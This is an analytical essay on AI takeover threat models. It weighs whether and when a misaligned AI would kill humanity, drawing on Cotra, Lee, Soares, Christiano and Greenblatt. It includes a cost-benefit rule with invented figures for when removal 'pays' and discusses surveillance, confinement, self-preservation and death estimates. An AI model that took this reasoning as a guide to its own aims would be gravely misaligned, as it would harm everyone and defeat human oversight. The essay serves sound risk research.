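No AI is close to this today. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. A tractor multiplies what a farmer can grow, but it would sit idle without anyone to work the farm. The newsletter defines "adequacy" as the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector by themselves, however badly. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow a sector down more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. An AI that removed humanity before its own supply chain reached adequacy would stop that supply chain completely.

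In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra guesses that sustaining AI now takes tens of millions of people. Lee stresses that their work is scattered. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, while someone else crawls under a building to connect a cable, so an AI could not gather all the people it needed in one place.

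Much of what these people know is also hard to replace. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while their machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Hayek thought no planner could gather this kind of knowledge. An AI that killed people too early would lose both their labour and knowledge that its own survival depended on.

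Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on what these workers know, because chip factories can't keep up with demand. This depends on people having passed on their knowledge before they die. Cotra adds that later AIs may be able to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. They would need enough time to learn this way.

Suppose a tenth of an AI's chips fail each year and it can't make new ones. After five years it would have 59% of them left, which might be enough to restart a factory, but after twenty years it would have only 12%. So if Lee's guess of decades applied to an AI, most of its hardware would be gone before it could make replacements.

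An answer posted under *AI alignment would a lazy self preservation instinct be* argues that an AI could remove humanity before replacing all human labour if it was confident that it could replace that labour later. Power plants, for instance, might go a long time without refuelling if people were no longer using electricity. On this view, the AI would weigh the risk of failing to rebuild against the risk that people would stop it or build a rival AI. That makes self-sufficiency a less reliable safeguard than Cotra's definition suggests, because an AI might act early if it was desperate or mistaken about its own abilities.

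### How soon machines could replace them

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20.

Part of their disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from adequate, because a human hand has a fine sense of touch and a human body can work for decades without going back to a factory. Binder sides more with Cotra, noting that people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including surgery.

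Even if today's robot bodies were good enough, building them in large numbers would take time. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 100 million in total by the fourteenth year. Production might grow faster once robots could do useful work, because they would pay for themselves quickly. In one of Binder's examples, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

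Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. Binder argues that the remaining human work would not limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a reasonable argument about growth, but it doesn't apply if people are removed. If everything the economy makes depends on that one task, production stops when the last people die, however well machines do the other nineteen.

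Cotra and Binder both expect companies to automate production as fast as they can because it is profitable, so an AI might not have to replace people in secret. If they are right, people will gradually remove the strongest practical reason for an AI to keep them alive, without any AI having to plan it.

### Keeping some people to work

An AI could also remove most people and force the rest to work for it. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. This might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. The workers would need fewer skills because the AI would tell them what to do.

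Cotra wants to track how many people AI depends on, because a takeover becomes easier if the number falls to thousands or hundreds. AI might then need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doubts the number could fall that low before robots can do everything, and thinks society would need tens of millions of workers until then.

An AI that kept tens of millions of people to work for it would still be running a society. It would have to feed them, look after their health and stop them from sabotaging its machines, and it would have to do this at work sites scattered around the world. It could watch people more closely than the Khmer Rouge's village militias did, but its workers would be handling the equipment it needed to survive.

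### What removal saves

An AI that managed without any people would be rid of some kinds of administration and would have to take over others:

| Task | While the AI governs people | After it has removed them |
|---|---|---|
| Food, housing and medicine | It has to provide them or let people provide them | Ends |
| Policing and persuasion | Necessary if people resist | Ends once no survivors can act |
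| Finding out what people want | Necessary for governing them well | Ends |
| Power, chips, mining and repairs | People and machines share the work | Machines do all of it |
| Adjusting to breakdowns and shortages | People do much of it without orders | The AI and its machines do all of it |

The third row matters most for Hayek's argument, because an AI without people would have only its own ends to serve. It would not need to discover what anyone would pay for a new dish. Its machines could also report their condition without the fear that made Khmer Rouge officials exaggerate their harvests.

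Its economy would be simpler too. Binder expects that an economy growing as fast as possible would make machinery, materials, energy and factories, and hardly any consumer goods. Whether AI could replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters would not matter.

But the last row of the table means that part of the knowledge problem would remain. Mines would flood and machines would wear out in ways that no plan could cover. Binder's tables record how much each industry buys, but not what its workers know about keeping it running. Even if an AI spread this work among many copies of itself, the copies would need a steady flow of new information, as the controller of the 1,000 switches does.

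The share of output saved by no longer providing for people would also shrink as the machine economy grew. According to Binder, people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If output doubled ten times, it would be 1,024 times as large, and the same consumption would take up less than 0.1% of it. If half of its output went to people, the economy would still double every 20 months.

Removing people would therefore free up the largest share of output for an AI at the start, when it still depended on their labour. By the time it could do without them, keeping them alive would take only a tiny share of output.

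## The risk to a ruling AI of leaving people unmanaged

An AI that no longer needed human labour might endanger itself by leaving people to govern themselves, even though keeping them alive would take few of its resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to defeat the first even if people had no chance of doing so themselves.

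Soares considers two ways an AI could protect itself without removing people. It could make its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any AI they might build later, or it could watch them closely enough to detect and stop every attempt to build one, despite their efforts to evade it. Soares thinks removing people would be easier than either, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The argument would apply even to an AI that had no use for the land, energy or materials that people live on.

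Soares gives no figures for this comparison, and the campaigns against rats and smallpox suggest that complete removal could be very hard. But an AI that feared only a rival AI wouldn't have to remove everyone. A few thousand people living by fishing and farming could not make advanced computer chips, and their descendants might need centuries to relearn how. The danger of a rival is therefore a reason to make industrial society collapse, but little reason to search for the last survivors. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on deaths from an AI takeover, raises a similar doubt in the comments on it, asking whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances of taking over any more than killing 30%.

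### Alternatives to removing people

An AI that worried about a rival could do any of these things:

- remove people;
- remove only their capacity to build advanced AI, by taking away chip factories and large data centres;
- confine them to places that it can guard;
- monitor them wherever they live, and step in when someone starts to build a rival;
- tolerate them, and rely on its own strength to defeat any rival.

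Removing people's capacity to build AI would take much less information than watching everyone. A factory for advanced chips is enormous, uses a great deal of power and takes years to build. Timothy Lee guessed that humanity might need decades to restart chip production without the people who now do it. If that is right, an AI that looked for new factories once a year would have many chances to find one. Existing chips would be harder to deal with, because they are spread across the world's offices and homes, and people might find ways to build a dangerous AI with fewer of them. Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to leave people alive and hold them permanently to a low level of technology, but leaves the reasons for a separate debate.

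Confining people would reduce the area the AI had to watch. But if they couldn't grow enough food there, the AI would have to feed them, and it would then be running a small society.

To monitor people where they live, the AI would need to be capable of worldwide surveillance. It might not have to watch everyone equally closely, since only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Suppose it assigned five copies of itself to each of the 100,000 people most able to build a rival, with each copy running on a one-kilowatt chip. Together the copies would use half a gigawatt, about as much as one large data centre. But the AI would first have to know who those people were, just as the Germans in the occupied Netherlands had to know whom to arrest, and someone not on its list could learn the same skills.

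A ruling AI could tolerate people without knowing what they were doing, as long as it was sure that it could defeat whatever they built.

Soares's argument works only if removal is better for the AI than each of these alternatives, not just easier than watching everyone on Earth.

### When removal pays

An AI that decided purely by weighing costs would remove people if

pL + M > A + W + S

The left side is what the AI would lose by leaving people alive. p is the chance that they build a rival AI before the ruling AI becomes too strong to challenge, L is the share of its resources the ruling AI would then lose, and M is the cost of monitoring people. The right side is what the ruling AI would lose by removing them. A is the cost of the attack, including the risk that it fails, W is the value of the work people would have done for the AI, and S is how much the AI would give up to keep people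 alive. Each cost is a share of all the resources the AI expects ever to control.

A rival might not take everything. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that several AIs could agree to divide the world's resources and leave people out of the negotiations. So suppose a rival would take half.

Suppose also that an AI is barely dominant and will need ten years to become too strong to challenge. In each of those years, people have a 1% chance of building a successful rival, or about 10% in total, so the AI's expected loss is 5%. If it attacks people, it has a 4% chance of failing and losing everything. An overwhelmingly dominant AI, by contrast, has a one in a billion chance of ever facing a successful rival. All of these numbers are invented.

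| | Barely dominant, needs human work | Barely dominant, has replaced human work | Overwhelmingly dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to a rival AI (pL) | 5% | 5% | 0.5 billionths |
| Monitoring (M) | 2% | 2% | 0.001 billionths |
| Cost and risk of attack (A) | 4% | 4% | 0.001 billionths |
| Lost human work (W) | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| Removal pays if S is below | Never pays | 2% | 0.5 billionths |

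While the barely dominant AI needs human work, it would lose far more than it gained by removing people. Once machines do that work, the AI gains by removing people unless it would give up at least 2% of its resources to keep them alive, which takes much more than a slight preference for their survival.

An overwhelmingly dominant AI would spare people if it were willing to give up one billionth of its resources to do so. Without that willingness, it would still remove them, because removing them would save it half a billionth. Its strength therefore doesn't protect people, since it leaves the AI with so little else to gain or lose that its slightest preference for or against them decides what happens to them.

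The result for the barely dominant AI depends heavily on how likely its attack is to fail. If that chance were 7% instead of 4%, removing people would no longer be the better choice, even if the AI had replaced human work. An AI weak enough to fear a rival built by people is probably also weak enough to lose a war against them. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggests that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may well fail. People who survived such an attempt would be much harder to surprise again.

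An AI that is growing stronger can also wait. Suppose the barely dominant AI needed only one year to become too strong to challenge, rather than ten. Its expected loss would fall to 0.5% from a rival and 0.2% from monitoring, so an attack with a 4% chance of losing everything would be worse than waiting. Greenblatt makes a similar argument about *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AIs gradually take over. He contends that killing people at the end of the story hardly changed the AIs' prospects, and that doing it earlier would have provoked a stronger response when they could simply keep gaining power. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay disagrees, arguing that an AI would find the rest of its plan much easier to predict with people out of the way.

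Removal therefore looks most attractive to an AI under a fairly narrow set of conditions. The AI must be strong enough to defeat people and able to manage without them, but still weak enough to have good reason to fear them for a long time.

### Why governments sometimes kill

Human rulers have sometimes chosen to kill people they could have ruled or shared power with. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents an economic model of that choice. It predicts that mass killings are most likely in polarized countries where workers produce little and natural resources such as oil or diamonds yield large rents (income beyond the cost of extraction). Mass killings are also more likely where institutions restrict how those rents are shared.

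A simplified example shows how these conditions could work together. Suppose one of two equally large groups controls the government, and the law gives each group half of the country's $10 billion a year in oil income. The other group pays the ruling group $2 billion a year in taxes from its work. If the other group disappeared, rulers who cared only about money would gain $5 billion a year in oil income and lose $2 billion in taxes, before counting the cost and danger of a massacre. If the other group were more productive and paid $8 billion in taxes, the rulers would lose $3 billion a year without it. If no law made the rulers share the oil income, they could keep all of it without killing anyone.

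Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups. They report that both comparisons confirm the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds, and of other key factors in the model. Resources are not distributed at random, so something else about resource-rich countries might explain part of the pattern. But the pattern is more convincing because it appears among ethnic groups as well as countries.

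An AI that had automated its whole economy would resemble a government with an enormous oil income and no use for its people's labour. In that respect, the model supports the worry that people become less safe as their work becomes less valuable. But the AI wouldn't need to share its resources, because nobody could force a singleton to. It could keep them all and still leave people alive, like the rulers in the example who don't have to share their oil. Its main reason for killing people would then be to prevent what they might do later, which is the danger Soares describes.

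In the comments on Redwood Research's essay, one commenter thinks coups are a poor comparison, since people who seize a government generally need a population to rule over and an AI would not. Greenblatt replies that rulers who live off minerals need very few of their citizens, yet coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Another commenter answers that such rulers still have to sell their minerals, and that mass murder would bring sanctions. Sanctions would not threaten an AI with its own factories in this way, because it would have no customers to lose.

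The commenters found a real weakness in the comparison, but Greenblatt's point doesn't depend only on trade. Plotters also avoid massacres because they don't want to make enemies of people who might have stayed at home. An AI that was not yet secure would have the same reason to avoid killing people, and Greenblatt adds that sparing them might help it keep human allies for a while.

### How much security a strong AI could buy

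The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict, especially if the AI is weak. But he thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of people seriously inconveniencing it. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

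Another commenter suggests that the AI could provide this security by assigning several superintelligent police to each person. Running them would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. The same police could look after people's homes and control any technology nearby. This challenges Soares's claim that monitoring would be harder than removal, because the AI would only need more copies of systems it already used everywhere else.

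The energy needed for AI police depends on how efficient they are. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each AI officer used the same amount, five for each of eight billion people would use 0.8 terawatts, or 4% of the energy that people use today. If each needed a kilowatt, like a powerful chip now, they would use 40 terawatts, twice what humanity uses. Both figures are far below 380 terawatts, which is about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

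Christiano's reply is therefore convincing if the AI has spread through the solar system. An AI that had only just taken over the Earth would have roughly the resources that people have now, and a trillionth of the energy people use is 20 watts, enough to run one human brain. People would also be most dangerous at this stage, since they would still have data centres and experts. Even 40 terawatts for a few years would be trivial compared with what the AI hoped to control eventually. But it might not have 40 terawatts available yet, and until it did, its monitoring would have to be less thorough.

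Soares answers that drawn-out fights over resources are unlikely, and suspects the two of them disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Soares adds that the essay was only meant to explain why an AI with no concern for people would kill them, and admits to not having thought much about the finer details.

If a single AI gains a decisive advantage quickly, people will have little time to build a rival and will pose little threat to it. Soares's belief in a quick victory therefore weakens the rival-AI argument, but not the argument that people would die as a by-product of the AI's expansion. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would still be at risk from missiles, sabotage or a competing AI. On this view, only an AI that improved extremely fast could leave people alive at little risk to itself,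 and Greenblatt is among those who find such fast improvement least plausible.

Christiano thinks people are most likely to die because powerful AIs are fighting each other and none of them can slow down for people's sake without risking defeat. Unlike in the danger Soares describes, the rivals would already exist, so removing people would not remove the rivals. People would die because they were in the way of the war.

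### Estimates of how many people would die

In a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would. These numbers are one person's judgements, and Greenblatt describes the essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. But the essay breaks the estimate down by cause, so readers can see what it depends on.

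The largest part of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion that kills people as a by-product. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and thinks such a motive would fail to save them about 15% to 20% of the time. Together, these estimates give about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. People might also survive because some AIs don't want to expand quickly. Allowing for this, there is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

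Greenblatt thinks AIs are much less likely to want people dead for its own sake. They might pick up during training some odd preference about humans, because training involves humans so heavily. This adds an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

The remaining deaths come from AIs killing people to gain or keep power, including to prevent a rival. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt guesses that this cause would kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. It therefore adds about 4 percentage points to the overall chance of extinction, but up to 21 points to the average share of people who die. On these numbers, killing for power could cause billions of deaths but would rarely cause extinction. That makes sense if only a working industrial society can produce a rival AI.

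Greenblatt combines the causes by starting with the 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

In the comments on Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt later raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. If the near-extinction figure covers only industrial expansion and the estimates for other causes stay the same, the overall chance of extinction would be around a third.

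One critic of these estimates expects a takeover to kill far more people, about 89% of humanity on average. The critic thinks outcomes will be extreme. Across all futures, with or without a takeover, the critic gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, a 63% chance that AI kills less than 1% of people, and only an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures give the 89% average if the extinction and in-between cases are the takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the in-between cases.

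The critic's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw an AI making the planet uninhabitable, they would resist desperately, and either they would stop it early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. A society can also limit the damage up to a point and then fail suddenly, as when an epidemic overwhelms its hospitals or an enemy defeats the army protecting its civilians. The critic adds that most fatal airliner crashes kill either a few passengers or all of them, since only a narrow range of impacts would kill about half.

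The wartime evidence partly supports this, because Germany's war economy absorbed heavy losses before it broke down. But most Germans survived the breakdown. Unlike passengers in a crashing airliner, people are spread across the planet and differ in how much they depend on industry. The critic's argument also assumes that resistance would remain a threat until nearly everyone was dead. If Christiano is right about how strong an advanced AI would be, even desperate resistance would not give it a reason to exterminate people.

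The critic also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as most of these arguments assume, because today's models often misbehave when they hallucinate or slip into a malicious persona. Such an AI might attack people even when removing them wouldn't benefit it. The decision rule can show what an AI would gain from removing people, but it can't predict what an AI that misjudges its own interests would do.

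Other estimates vary just as much. In a 2023 discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. A commenter in the same discussion first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered this to 20%.

The forecasts vary partly because people define death differently. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI copies people's minds into a computer against their will, or rewires their brains so that they approve of it. The commenter who went from 50% to 20% leaves out cases in which an AI freezes people's brains and later revives them. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and report different numbers of deaths.

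But the most important disagreement is about what AIs would want. Another commenter on Redwood Research's essay shares many of its intuitions but sees only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would have any reason to care about people even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that estimate would lower the chance of a small motive saving people from about 70% to about 10%. No one has observed an AI takeover that could settle which guess is closer.

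### Patience and slight caring

An AI's patience could make it more or less dangerous to people. An impatient AI might refuse even a short delay to keep people alive. But Greenblatt points out that it would also gain less from taking over, especially if the takeover was slow, and would be more willing to accept a deal with people instead. It would care less about future rivals too. If it valued each year half as much as the year before, it would count a loss ten years away at about a thousandth of its full size. A patient AI would take that loss seriously, but it would also be more willing to spend years guarding against it.

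Greenblatt and the critics also mean different things by "slight caring". A commenter on Redwood Research's essay gives the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. This person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Suppose that an AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare the Earth. If it liked people only slightly, it would compare them with a whole galaxy and choose the galaxy.

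Greenblatt replies that caring here means being willing to give up a billionth of what one has, however much that is. Humans seem to care in this way at least some of the time. Even people who judge actions mainly by how much good they do overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter objects that this generalizes from a single example, and that minds formed in other circumstances would probably want different things.

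In the decision rule, S is what the AI would actually give up, so if it liked people but always chose something it liked better, S would be zero. Greenblatt now gives only a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive.

Greenblatt puts more hope in trade. An AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared people. It might also bargain with distant civilizations that it could never contact, with each side acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Greenblatt gives a 75% chance that this would make it worthwhile for AIs to keep people alive, on the large condition that they care about such bargains and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Another participant in the discussion points out that some trading partners might prefer a stored copy of humanity, which an AI could trade to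 more partners and could use to recreate people later.

Soares accepts in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like people. But it might act on that concern by replacing people with beings it liked better. Soares suggests that humans who set out to preserve nature might also end up redesigning it, for example so that wild animals no longer suffered.
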